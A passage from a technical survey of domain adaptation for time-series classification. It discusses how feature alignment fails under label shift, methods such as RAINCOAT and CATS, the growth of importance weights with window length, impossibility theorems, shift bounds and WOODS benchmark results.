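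Johansson and colleagues state that the two conditionals agree for general input distributions only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that one could recover the window from its features. This condition is slightly too strict, because the conditionals still agree if the encoder merges only windows with the same label probabilities. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) argues that a non-invertible encoder may keep everything relevant to the label, but that nobody can design one for a domain they have no data from. It therefore recommends a nearly invertible encoder, trained by penalising errors in reconstructing the input.

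However, invertibility conflicts with alignment. If every window can be recovered from its features, an ideal discriminator can separate the domains as well from the features as from the raw windows. Making the domains harder for it to separate therefore requires mapping different windows to the same features. Whether this merging is harmless depends on the labels of the merged windows, and target labels are unavailable.

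### Matched features with every label wrong

Zhao and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how badly aligning features across domains can fail. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. Labelling inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 as 1 is correct in both domains, so λ is zero and a single P(Y|X) fits both.

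Let the encoder add 1 to inputs up to zero and subtract 1 from positive inputs. Both domains' features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But in the source the label is 1 when z is above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 when z is below 1/2. Any classifier is right about a given z in exactly one of the two domains, so

$$R_S+R_T=1 .$$

A classifier with no source errors gets every target label wrong. The bound still holds, because λ for the encoded inputs has risen from 0 to 1.

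The encoder lost no information within either domain, since each domain's features still determine its labels. The errors arose because it aligned the two domains in the wrong orientation. If it had mapped each target input x to 2 − x, the features would have matched just as well and every target prediction would have been correct. The training objective is zero for both encoders.

Matching features across domains can fail even when a perfect domain-invariant representation exists, as an example by Johansson and colleagues shows. Each input has two measurements, and the encoder must keep one of them. The label depends on the sign of the second measurement. In the source the two signs are always opposite, and in the target they are always the same. Keeping either measurement gives matched features and allows zero source error. A classifier with zero source error then gets every target label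 right if the encoder kept the second measurement, and every one wrong if it kept the first. Covariate shift holds, but the data give no reason to choose the second measurement over the first.

The same thing happens in the gain example. The second source class and the first target class already have the same features under any shared encoder. When the classes are equally common, the overall feature distributions can then match only if the first source class, at level 1, and the second target class, at level 4, also get the same features. Perfect alignment therefore pairs each source class with the wrong target class, and the target error is exactly one minus the source error. With long windows, the unaligned source classifier gets half of the target windows right, while a perfectly aligned one with no source errors gets none right. The same encoder would be perfect if the first class had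 actually moved from level 1 to level 4.

A separate encoder for the target removes this constraint but not the ambiguity. Subtracting 1.5 from every target reading puts the classes at 0.5 and 2.5, and the source cut-off of 1.5 then separates them almost perfectly. This is the right correction if the gain changed, but if the first class had moved above the second, the same subtraction would put nearly every window in the wrong class.

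### When the class frequencies differ

In these examples the classes are equally common in both domains. When class frequencies differ, matching the features causes errors even if the signals within each class are the same in both domains.

Suppose again that walking falls from 50% of windows in the source to 10% in the target. If the features match exactly, the classifier predicts walking equally often in both domains. If it makes no source errors, it predicts walking for 50% of the target windows, so at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong. If the signal determines the label, the source classifier would have made no errors without alignment.

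Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the label frequencies differ by at least as much as the features do, then

$$R_S+R_T\ge\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(P_S(Y),P_T(Y))-d_{JS}(P_S(Z),P_T(Z))\Big)^2 .$$

This lower bound rises as the features match more closely, and it applies even if each domain has its own encoder. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to discriminators that also take the model's predictions as input.

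The bound can be weak. In the walking example it guarantees only that total error is at least about 7%, while simple counting gives 40%. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it also gives zero in their counterexample, where label frequencies match and every target label is predicted wrongly. Equal class frequencies are therefore necessary for perfect alignment to give zero error, but they aren't sufficient.

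Their experiments used adversarial alignment on three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. Target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to the difference in digit frequencies. That fits the theory, but they did no run with equal frequencies, so other effects of long training could have contributed. Whatever the cause, choosing when to stop training would require target labels.

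### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues weaken label shift to generalised label shift, which requires each class to have the same distribution of features, but not of signals, in both domains:

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y .$$

A class's signals may differ between domains as long as the encoder removes the difference, and class frequencies may change freely. For example, handwritten digits from two collections look different, but suitably extracted outlines might look alike.

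If features have the same distribution within each class in both domains, a classifier that uses them has the same error rate on each class in both. Its overall error in either domain therefore can't exceed its source error rate on the worst class, whatever the class frequencies. Labelled source data are enough to measure that rate. Matching only the overall feature distribution doesn't give this guarantee.

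Matching overall features across domains does not equalise the conditional distributions. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that if class frequencies differ between domains, and no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others', no encoder can match the features both overall and within each class. The overall distribution is the sum of the class distributions weighted by frequency, so identical class distributions with different frequencies give different overall distributions. They add that no encoder can correct the whole shift by itself, because it changes the inputs but not P(Y), so some weighting by class is always necessary.

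Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight each source class by w_y = P_T(y)/P_S(y) and match the target features to the weighted source features. They estimate the weights with the same calculation that recovered the share of walking from a detector's hit and false-alarm rates. If C is the matrix of source frequencies for each pair of predicted and true class, and μ is the vector of frequencies of each predicted class in the target, then w = C⁻¹μ.

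The calculation is correct only if generalised label shift already holds, but the encoder needs the weights to make it hold. In practice, the weights and the encoder improve together during training. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) warns that modelling both shifts jointly on learned features makes it doubtful that the data determine the answer. The problem arises even without learned features. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, considers shifts that multiply the source density by one factor for the input and another for the label, which amounts to label shift followed by covariate shift. Even for this narrow family, unlabelled target inputs do not determine the two factors without further constraints.

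Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove that matching the weighted features is enough if each class has its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, the weights are 1, the features match, and each class has its own region, but the regions are swapped in the target. Requiring the regions to be the same in both domains is again an assumption about target labels.

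Another way to match classes is to guess the target labels. *CPDA* does this with the classifier's own predicted probabilities, called pseudo-labels. It proves that replacing the true probabilities with pseudo-labels changes the target error by at most a constant times the average gap between the two. In the swapped example, the pseudo-labelled classes would match the source classes perfectly, but the gap would be as large as possible. The guarantee depends on how good the pseudo-labels are, which can't be measured without target labels.

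### RAINCOAT: align, then correct

*Domain Adaptation for Time Series Under Feature and Label Shifts* (He, Queen and colleagues, 2023) introduces RAINCOAT, the most direct attempt to handle these problems for time series. One branch of its encoder is an ordinary network that reads the window as a sequence. The other applies a Fourier transform, which splits the window into oscillations of different frequencies, and processes the amplitude and phase of the slower ones.

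In the first stage, RAINCOAT trains on the sum of three losses: the classification error on source windows, the error in reconstructing source windows from their features, and the Sinkhorn divergence between source and target features. He et al. chose this divergence, a smoothed form of optimal transport, because it still gives a useful training signal when the two sets of features don't overlap at all, as can happen with amplitudes.

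The second stage retrains the encoder and decoder to reconstruct only target windows. This is meant to find classes that the source doesn't contain. Alignment will have pushed windows from an unknown class towards some known class. He and colleagues expect retraining to pull these windows away, and to move windows from shared classes less.

The third stage measures the movement by comparing the similarity between each target window's features and its assigned class's reference vector before and after retraining. If the changes within a predicted class form two clear groups, RAINCOAT rejects windows as unknown when their change exceeds the centre of the upper group.

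The case for frequency features is that they may vary less between people. He and colleagues show one pair of people whose walking signals look very different over time but have similar spectra. They also define a frequency shift as a change in the distribution of spectra while P(Y|spectrum) stays the same. The full Fourier transform determines the window, so this assumes nothing beyond equal P(Y|X). But their encoder uses only the low frequencies, and P(Y|low frequencies) can differ across domains even when P(Y|full spectrum) is the same.

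Frequency features seem to help. On one activity dataset, accuracy was 75% without adaptation, 82% with Sinkhorn alignment of the time features alone, and 94% with the frequency branch added. Much of the gain came from choosing better features to align.

The correction stage handles only one kind of misalignment. In WISDM, another activity dataset, one source participant never jogs, while the target participant jogs 33% of the time. If the features matched perfectly, a classifier with no source errors would never predict jogging, so it would get at least that 33% wrong. Correction can help by marking those windows as unknown, but it cannot detect a swap between two shared classes because it leaves their labels unchanged. The first stage doesn't prevent a swap either, since its reconstruction loss covers only source windows and so does not rule out the folding encoder in Zhao and colleagues'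 example.

### CATS: matching correlations between channels

The correlations among a wrist sensor's channels tend to depend on the wearer. In *CATS*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define correlation shift as a difference between domains in the correlations among channels. They tested every ordered pair of the 30 people in an activity dataset and found a significant difference in 78% of pairs on average.

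As a remedy, they freeze a transformer trained on the source and insert a small adapter after each block. The adapter applies a short filter to each channel over time, then mixes the channels using attention. They train the adapters with three losses: classification error on the source, forecasting error on the unlabelled target, and the MMD between the channel correlations of the source features and those of the adapted target features. The adapters add about 1% to the parameter count, and in the experiments they raised average accuracy over the same transformers without them.

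The theory covers only the correlations. Lin and colleagues prove that some matrix A makes the correlations of AX_T equal to those of X_S, and that an attention layer can approximate it. But −A works equally well, because flipping the sign of every channel leaves all correlations unchanged. Suppose the two classes are lying on the left side and lying on the right side, which an accelerometer distinguishes by the direction of gravity along one axis. A and −A then give opposite labels, so one of them is wrong, but both have the same correlation loss. In practice a complete flip is unlikely because the adapter only adds a small correction to its input, but the propositions don't include this property of the architecture.

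Correlations can also contain information about the label. In one of their examples, insulin peaks together with blood glucose in people without diabetes, but later in people with it. If the task were to detect diabetes, that delay would be evidence of the label. A clinic that sees more diabetic patients would have different average correlations for that reason alone, and matching them to the source domain's would erase part of the difference between the classes.

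### Normalising each window

The simplest alignment method needs no training. Many models subtract each window's own mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

This is a fixed feature map, the same in every domain, and afterwards every window has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It makes one aspect of the domains match exactly. It also merges all windows that differ only in offset and scale, so if P(Y|X) is equal across domains,

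$$P_d(y\mid\tilde x)=\int P(y\mid\tilde x,\mu,\sigma)\,P_d(\mu,\sigma\mid\tilde x)\,d\mu\,d\sigma .$$

If offset and scale give no further information about the label once the shape is known, the conditional distribution of the label given the shape stays the same across domains. Otherwise, that distribution depends on how common each offset and scale is in the domain.

Sometimes rescaling makes the conditionals more alike. If the gain in the earlier example multiplies the noise as well as the movement, so that x = g(m + ε), then dividing a window by its standard deviation cancels g. The rescaled windows of each class then have the same distribution in both domains. If the class frequencies also match across domains, so does the conditional, although it differed for the raw readings. But subtracting the mean as well, as the standard recipe does, removes m, which was the only difference between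 the classes. Choosing a useful rescaling therefore requires knowing how the gain acts and where the class information is.

Activity recognition has the same problem. Standing and lying differ mainly in the direction of gravity, which appears in a window as a constant offset on each axis. Sitting still and running differ greatly in scale. Normalisation removes both differences, and it also scales up the sensor noise of a motionless wrist to the size of a runner's arm swing.

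Most of the evidence on normalisation comes from forecasting. Reversible instance normalisation removes the offset and scale of the past window before the model makes a forecast, then restores them in the output. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) compared this method with normalising all data by a single mean and standard deviation from the training set, and tested both on users and dates that the model had not seen. When forecasting 24 steps from 168, the reversible method cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 for electricity use, but raised it from 6.51 to 7.30 for road traffic. The traffic series already differed little in offset and scale, and normalising them increased the measured distance between training and test data.

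Berthelier and colleagues also show why the method can't remove concept shift, using a signal that rises until it hits a ceiling. A rising window far below the ceiling can have the same shape as one near it, so after normalisation the model receives the same input for both, but the first continues to rise and the second flattens out. The original method's learned scale and offset made no useful difference, because the relation between past and future offsets isn't constant in real data.

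Unlike a forecaster, a classifier has no final step that restores the offset and scale, so it loses any class information they contain unless it also receives μ and σ as inputs. Supplying μ and σ restores that information, but it also brings back the differences between domains that normalisation was meant to remove.

### When alignment helps

Defenders of alignment can reply that these counterexamples are contrived. Nobody deliberately trains an encoder to map one class onto another, and a window of walking data from a new wearer usually looks more like walking than like sitting. If each class's signals shift only a little between domains and the class frequencies match, aligning the two feature distributions should match each class with its counterpart.

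CPDA gives one formal version of this reply. If the class frequencies π(c) are equal in both domains, and the loss belongs to the family of functions that its MMD compares, with size at most B, then

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+B\sum_c \pi(c)\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_S(X\mid c),P_T(X\mid c)\big).$$

If the features of each class move only a little between domains, accuracy falls only a little, even for a classifier trained on the source without alignment. Alignment is therefore useful only when the classes move far enough to cause errors, but not so far that a class ends up nearer to a different class in the other domain than to its own counterpart.

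One such case again has two classes at levels 1 and 2, with ten readings per window and a target sensor that reads 0.3 too high. We align the domains by adding a constant to every target reading so that both domains have the same average, and we leave the source cut-off at 1.5. For the last column, we first weight the source classes by the true target frequencies.

| Second class in the target | No alignment | Averages matched | Averages matched after weighting |
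|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of windows | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% of windows | 76% | 66% | 94% |

When the two classes are equally common in both domains, matching the average readings removes the sensor's offset exactly. If the second class makes up only 10% of target windows, the target average is 1.4, below the source average of 1.5, even though the sensor reads 0.3 too high. Matching then adds 0.1 to readings that should be lowered by 0.3, and accuracy falls below that of the unaligned classifier. Weighting by class frequency fixes this only if the target frequencies are known. The average alone can't determine them, because an offset of −0.1 with 50% of windows in the second class also gives 1.4. The full distribution of readings would distinguish the two cases if the classes form distinct clusters and keep their shape and spacing, but that is another assumption about P(X|Y).

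Whether the defenders' conditions hold depends partly on how researchers collected the data. Benchmarks made from scripted recordings come close to meeting the frequency condition, but recordings of an ordinary day usually don't.

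## Long sequences, missing overlap and what theory can guarantee

Alignment changes the features so that the domains look alike. Importance weighting, the older method that Shimodaira studied, reweights the source examples without changing the windows. If the covariate shift assumption holds and the source covers the target, it gives the right answer with enough data, but the amount needed grows very quickly with the length of the window.

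### How importance weighting works

Write w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) for the weight of window x, which is the density ratio. If P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, the target error of a classifier f equals a weighted source error:

$$R_T(f)=\int p_T(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,w(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,dx=E_S\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by p_S(x), so it works only under the overlap condition, meaning that the source can produce every window that the target produces.

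The weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution, but they can vary a lot. If a few windows have very large weights, they dominate the training error, and a different sample would give a very different classifier. As a rule of thumb, n weighted windows are about as informative as n/E_S[w²] unweighted ones, where E_S[w²] is the average squared weight over the source distribution.

### How the weights grow with length

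Suppose the steps of a window are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that their mean is 0 in the source and d in the target. For one step, the weight and its average square are

$$w(x)=e^{dx-d^2/2},\qquad E_S[w^2]=E_S\big[e^{2dx-d^2}\big]=e^{2d^2-d^2}=e^{d^2}.$$

A window's weight is the product of its T step weights, so the average squared weight is exp(Td²). The table also gives the best possible accuracy at guessing a window's domain when half the windows come from each domain.

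| Steps | Squared weight, d = 0.1 | Guessing the domain, d = 0.1 | Squared weight, d = 0.5 | Guessing the domain, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 52% | 1.28 | 60% |
| 16 | 1.17 | 58% | 55 | 84% |
| 128 | 3.6 | 71% | 8 × 10¹³ | 99.8% |
| 1,280 | 360,000 | 96% | 9 × 10¹³⁸ | almost 100% |

With 128 steps and d = 0.1, weighting loses the equivalent of about 72% of the data, which is tolerable, but with d = 0.5 it fails. A typical source window then has a weight of about one ten-millionth, while a typical target window has a weight of about nine million. Only one source window in 130 million has a weight that high. In a training set of 10,000 windows, the few with the largest weights determine the result, and the average weight is usually far below 1.

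### What correlation changes

Real sensor readings are correlated from one step to the next, so each step adds less new evidence about the domain. If the covariance matrix Σ of the window is the same in both domains and every step's mean shifts by d, the average squared weight is

$$E_S[w^2]=\exp\!\big(d^2\,\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1\big),$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. The quantity multiplying d² acts as the number of independent steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 128 steps count as only 7.7. For d = 0.5 the average squared weight falls from 8 × 10¹³ to 6.8. The growth is slower but still exponential, and at 1,280 steps the figure is 26 million.

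Correlation can also make the problem worse. In a smooth signal, a small pattern that flips sign at every step stands out because the source almost never produces it. With the same correlation of 0.9, an alternating shift of only 0.1 gives an average squared weight of 3 × 10¹⁰ at 128 steps. Electrical interference could produce such a shift.

The average squared weight stops growing with sequence length only if some source of variation lasts for the whole window. Suppose half of the variance comes from an offset that is constant within a window but differs between windows, for example because the source data come from many people whose watches are calibrated differently. A constant shift then has no more effect than it would over two independent steps, and for d = 0.5 the average squared weight stays below 1.65 at any length. But this helps only if the target differs from the source only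 in that offset.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove general versions of these results in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. They compare treated and untreated patients, but their mathematics applies to any two input distributions. Under their strict overlap condition, the probability of either group given any input is at most 1 − η. With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, every weight must lie between 1/9 and 9.

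Strict overlap limits how much information a window can hold about its domain, whatever the window's length. This information is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of what each step adds given the steps before it. For η = 0.1 the limit is 1.76, so each of 128 steps can add at most 0.014 on average. An independent step adds that much if its mean shifts by 0.17 standard deviations. With 1,280 steps, the shift falls to 0.05 standard deviations.

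They also show that under strict overlap, the average difference in means must approach zero as inputs are added, unless a few shared factors account for nearly all the variance. This restriction applies even to ordinary stationary ergodic processes. Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, likewise find strict overlap very restrictive when the inputs follow a Gaussian process, the natural model for whole curves.

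One exception is when the domains differ only in how common each value of some hidden state is, because overlap in that state then guarantees overlap in the whole window. Under label shift, for example, if walking falls from 50% to 10% of windows and each activity's signals keep the same distribution, every window's weight lies between 0.2 and 1.8, however long the window is.

### Attempts to tame the weights

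Practitioners sometimes trim the data by dropping windows that lack overlap. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of windows left is at most the error rate of the best domain classifier divided by η. With 128 independent steps, d = 0.5 and η = 0.1, at most 2.3% of the windows remain.

Another remedy raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model for each of several values of λ and average the fits, because the best value depends on unknown features of the problem. In the normal example, these weights, rescaled to average 1, have an average square of exp(λ²Td²). Reducing this to 3.6 at T = 128 and d = 0.5 requires λ = 0.2. But the weighted source then has a mean of λd = 0.1, so the correction covers only a fifth of the distance to the target.

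In practice the weights must also be estimated. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allows weights with no upper limit. Its method estimates the ratio of the target density to a mixture of both densities, a ratio with a known maximum, then caps the estimate and converts it back to a weight. The guarantees assume independent samples, smooth functions and a finite average of some power of the weight above the second. The best range of results also requires more unlabelled than labelled data. The work is purely theoretical and does not treat sequences. In the normal example, every power of the weight has a finite average at any length, but the error bound includes the square root of the average cubed weight. That average is exp(3Td²), or about 5 × 10⁴¹ for 128 steps and d = 0.5.

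It may be better not to weight at all. If no weight exceeds B, the target error is at most B times the source error. The same bound holds for the excess over the best possible error, so a source model close to the true rule also does well on the target. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, extend this to unbounded weights, provided very large ones are rare enough. In their simulations, the unweighted model sometimes beat weighted ones even when the true weights were available. Their result requires the source to cover the target, and the simplest version of their tail condition excludes the normal example even for a single step.

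### True but empty

The table's last row illustrates a general fact about stationary ergodic processes. A process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, and ergodic if one long recording is enough to measure them all. Any two different processes of this kind differ in some average, such as the mean, the variance or the frequency of some short pattern. As a window grows, its measured average approaches its own domain's value, so a cut-off between the two values identifies the domain with an error that approaches zero. In the limit, the two domains have no windows in common.

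If source and target windows do not overlap, the covariate shift assumption is always true, because a single P(Y|X) can equal the source's conditional on source windows and the target's on all others. A model could then learn the source conditional perfectly without learning anything about the target's.

In the gain example, if each window covers one activity, the assumption is false at any window length, because windows at level 2 come from the second class in the source and the first in the target. If the input is instead a day's recording with both activities, it reveals the gain, and the assumption can hold because one rule gives the right label in both domains. But every source recording has levels 1 and 2, so the model cannot learn from the source labels what level 2 means on a day that also contains level 4.

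Without overlap, a model may still work on the target domain, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the label depends on the window only through some summary, such as the frequency of an arm swing, only that summary has to overlap. D'Amour and colleagues describe the corresponding condition for treatment effects. Choosing the summary still requires an assumption about how the target labels arise, because target inputs alone aren't enough to determine which parts of a window matter.

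### The four quadrants

The two-measurement example from Johansson and colleagues, which the previous section used to argue against alignment, is a problem for every method. On a plot of the two measurements, source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, target points fill the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, and the label is 1 in the upper half.

The source labels fit the rule "label 1 if the point is in the left half" equally well, but the two rules disagree on every target point. Any classifier's target error rates under the two rules sum to 1, so no method can guarantee a target error below 50% without further assumptions. More data doesn't help, and neither does importance weighting, because it gives every source point a weight of zero.

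Johansson and colleagues conclude that the label is not identifiable on the target whenever two rules fit all the data and assumptions but predict differently there. They propose measuring only the lack of coverage, meaning target inputs that fall where the source density is low. In one pair of toy problems, this measure was 0 where the source covered the target and 0.33 where it didn't, but the MMD was higher in the first problem than in the second.

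### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions are enough for a learner that has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They considered three:

- The source and target inputs are similar, as measured by the disagreement distance in the bound behind alignment.
- Some classifier in the chosen family has a low error on both domains.
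- Covariate shift holds.

Similar input distributions and a single classifier that does well on both domains are enough for domain adaptation, even without covariate shift. "Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. When covariate shift is combined with only one of them, there are cases where any learner, with any amount of data, has a target error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

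Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough to guarantee that a learner succeeds on the target, as the following example shows. The source lies on the odd points of a fine grid and the target on the even points. Any interval contains almost equal shares of both, so a fine enough grid makes the inputs as similar as one likes, as measured by classifiers that apply a single cut-off. All source points have the label 0. The target points could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds either way because the domains share no point. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it must fail in at least one.

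A second construction concerns weighting. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have label 1 except in a band near the top. Target inputs all lie in the thin strip above that band. The classifier again uses one cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it, and the best cut-off for the source predicts 0 throughout the strip. If the target label there is 1, the source classifier gets every target input wrong, and reweighting makes every prediction correct. If the target label is 0, the reverse happens. This second case violates covariate shift because the source label in the strip is 1, but alternating source and target points within the strip restores the assumption, and the learner again cannot distinguish the cases.

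These are worst cases, and a rule that changes between neighbouring grid points seems unrealistic for human wrist movement. Requiring similar windows to have similar labels would exclude the grid. Still, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which is easier to obtain. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, so the number of examples needed is still an obstacle for sequences.

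### Why unlabelled target data cannot test the assumption

The target distribution factors as p_T(x)p_T(y|x), and the probability of an unlabelled sample depends only on p_T(x). Unless a further assumption links the two factors, any conditional can occur with any input distribution. For the same input distribution, a test based on unlabelled windows would therefore reject equal conditionals just as often when the conditionals are equal as when they differ.

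Labelled target windows make it possible to test the assumption where the domains overlap. If both wearers produce the same short windows but with different labels, the assumption is false. Target labels cannot refute it for long windows that never recur across domains. They can show that the source classifier fails, but the labelling rule may have changed, or the classifier may have extrapolated an unchanged rule poorly. Telling these apart requires comparing windows that are similar but not identical, which means deciding what counts as similar.

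### Bounds that measure both shifts

Recent bounds make that decision explicitly. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that older bounds include an average difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is undefined without overlap. They therefore use optimal transport to pair each source input with target inputs, keeping the total distance small, and compare the labels within each pair. The resulting bound, which also appears in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, is

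$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\mathrm{cpt}}.$$

S_cov is the transport distance between the inputs, and S_cpt is the average difference in labels within the pairs. L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input. The other two constants limit how fast the loss changes with the label and with the output.

The bound does not assume overlap or equal conditionals, and it covers regression and noisy labels. But its estimators assume independent samples, and S_cpt requires labelled target data. Anyone who has those labels can measure the target error directly, so the bound is more useful for breaking a known failure into parts than for predicting one.

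S_cpt can also be positive when P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, so it doesn't measure concept shift in the sense of a changed P(Y|X). The two wearers have the same P(Y|X) if their activity follows from movement strength by the same rule. But if one sits 60% of the time and runs 5%, while the other sits 20% and runs 45%, then however their windows are paired, at least 40% of the pairs must have different activities, so S_cpt is at least 0.4. S_cpt equals the usual quantity for concept shift when the input distributions are the same.

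Long windows also make S_cov harder to estimate. The standard estimate is too high for finite samples, and with N examples of d dimensions the excess shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). For a window of 384 numbers, halving the excess would take 2³⁸⁴ times as much data. Chen and Xia's correction splits each sample in half, measures the distance between the halves, and uses that distance to remove the excess. The corrected estimate was accurate in simulations with 70 dimensions.

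The bound was tested on enzyme stability, two image datasets and synthetic data, but not on time series. Across 120 enzyme families, it was mostly just above the measured error. On the harder image dataset, it was looser but followed the same trend. For the images, the shifts were measured in the network's last layer of features, partly because L_h is hard to analyse for a large network. A time-series version would probably do the same, and would then describe the conditional distribution given those features, not given the window itself.

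### Bounds for dependent data

All of these results treat the examples as independent, but successive windows from one recording are not. The usual remedy assumes that the series is β-mixing, meaning that the influence of the past on data k steps ahead, written β(k), falls to zero as k grows. One can then keep a single example from every k steps and treat the examples as nearly independent, though a larger k leaves fewer of them. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) quantifies this trade-off for convolutional networks trained on a single sequence. A series of m steps gives about m/k examples, and their joint distribution differs from that of independent ones by at most (m/k)β(k).

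Such bounds can also allow a change in distribution. Wu and colleagues credit Kuznetsov and Mohri with the first ones for forecasting non-stationary series. These add penalties to the training error for dependence and for the discrepancy between the training and target distributions. *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) restates a result of this kind under the assumption that the series converges to a single long-run distribution. If it converges exponentially fast, dependence adds little to the bound, and the error term shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. The assumption suits a single series that settles down, but not a move to a new wearer, whose long-run distribution is different.

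*Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) bounds the target error when the source examples come from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The bound loosens as the chain's starting state affects later states for longer. The result is for nodes in a graph, not time series.

The bound closest to the problem of sequences under shift, and one that its author tested on real series, is by Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*. The world switches between a calm and a crisis regime, and each regime has a fixed joint distribution of inputs and labels. Let π be the share of crisis in the training data, p the probability that a calm period turns into a crisis at the next step, and R₀ and R₁ the model's errors in calm and in crisis. If the present is calm, then

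$$R_{\text{next}}-R_{\text{train}}=(p-\pi)(R_1-R_0).$$

The regime is a hidden variable whose frequency changes while everything else stays fixed, as in the earlier averaging equation. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of starting after each calm day and an 8% chance of ending after each crisis day. Crises then fill 20% of days in the long run, but only 2% of the days that follow a calm day. A model with an error of 10% on calm days and 30% on crisis days has an average error of 14% over the history and 10.4% on days that follow a calm day.

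Poudel's bound replaces R₁ − R₀ with a measure of how well classifiers can tell the regimes apart, plus the lowest joint error over the two regimes. It also replaces the number of observations n with an effective number of at least

$$\frac{n\,g}{\ln(nC)+2},$$

where g is the sum of the two switching probabilities and C is one over the long-run share of the rarer regime. With the rates above, 25 years of trading days, about 6,300 observations, guarantee only about 51 effective ones. Poudel also proves that a learner trained only on calm data cannot avoid a penalty for the coming crisis, whatever the sample size.

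Computing the bound requires regime labels for the training data, the switching probabilities, and an estimate of how distinguishable the regimes are. Poudel tested it on synthetic data and on 25 years of global equity indices. When he used the share of crisis days that actually followed the training period, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap between training and deployment error. When he estimated that share from the training data alone, the correlation was not significant; the features could be used to recognize a crisis but not to predict when the next one would come.

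## Accuracy measured across people, devices and machines

The bounds in the previous section depend on quantities that are unknown for a new wearer or machine. Benchmarks instead measure the loss of accuracy directly. Researchers collect labelled recordings from every domain, train the model without one domain's labels, and then score it against them. The score shows how much accuracy the model loses, but not how much of that loss comes from unfamiliar inputs, a difference in P(Y|X), or a target domain that is harder for any model.

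### New devices, machines and age groups

In 2022 Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tested ERM on five real classification tasks in WOODS. They trained on all domains but one, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. For comparison, they also trained a model on all the domains, including the test domain, and measured its accuracy on recordings kept out of training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the test domains.

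| Task | Domains | Test domain in training | Test domain held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phones and watches (HHAR) | 5 devices | 93.4 | 84.4 |
| Sleep stage (CAP) | 5 recording machines | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Sleep stage (SEDFx) | 4 age groups | 72.5 | 67.3 |
| Imagined hand movement from EEG (PCL) | 3 research datasets | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| Signed word from video (LSA64) | 5 groups of signers | 86.6 | 53.4 |

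Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did not use accuracy on the training domains for the third column, because a model can do well there with a pattern that could never work in the test domain. The gap between training-domain and test-domain accuracy would then overstate how much a better method could recover.

On HHAR, a single network without the device name as an input averaged 93.4% accuracy, so one rule fits all five devices fairly well. If two devices produce the same windows equally often, the earlier test with a pooled classifier implies that their conditionals differ by at most about 13 percentage points on average. If they rarely produce the same window, there are few windows on which their conditionals could conflict. ERM still lost nine points on a new device because it did not learn a rule that fits all five from the other four devices' data.

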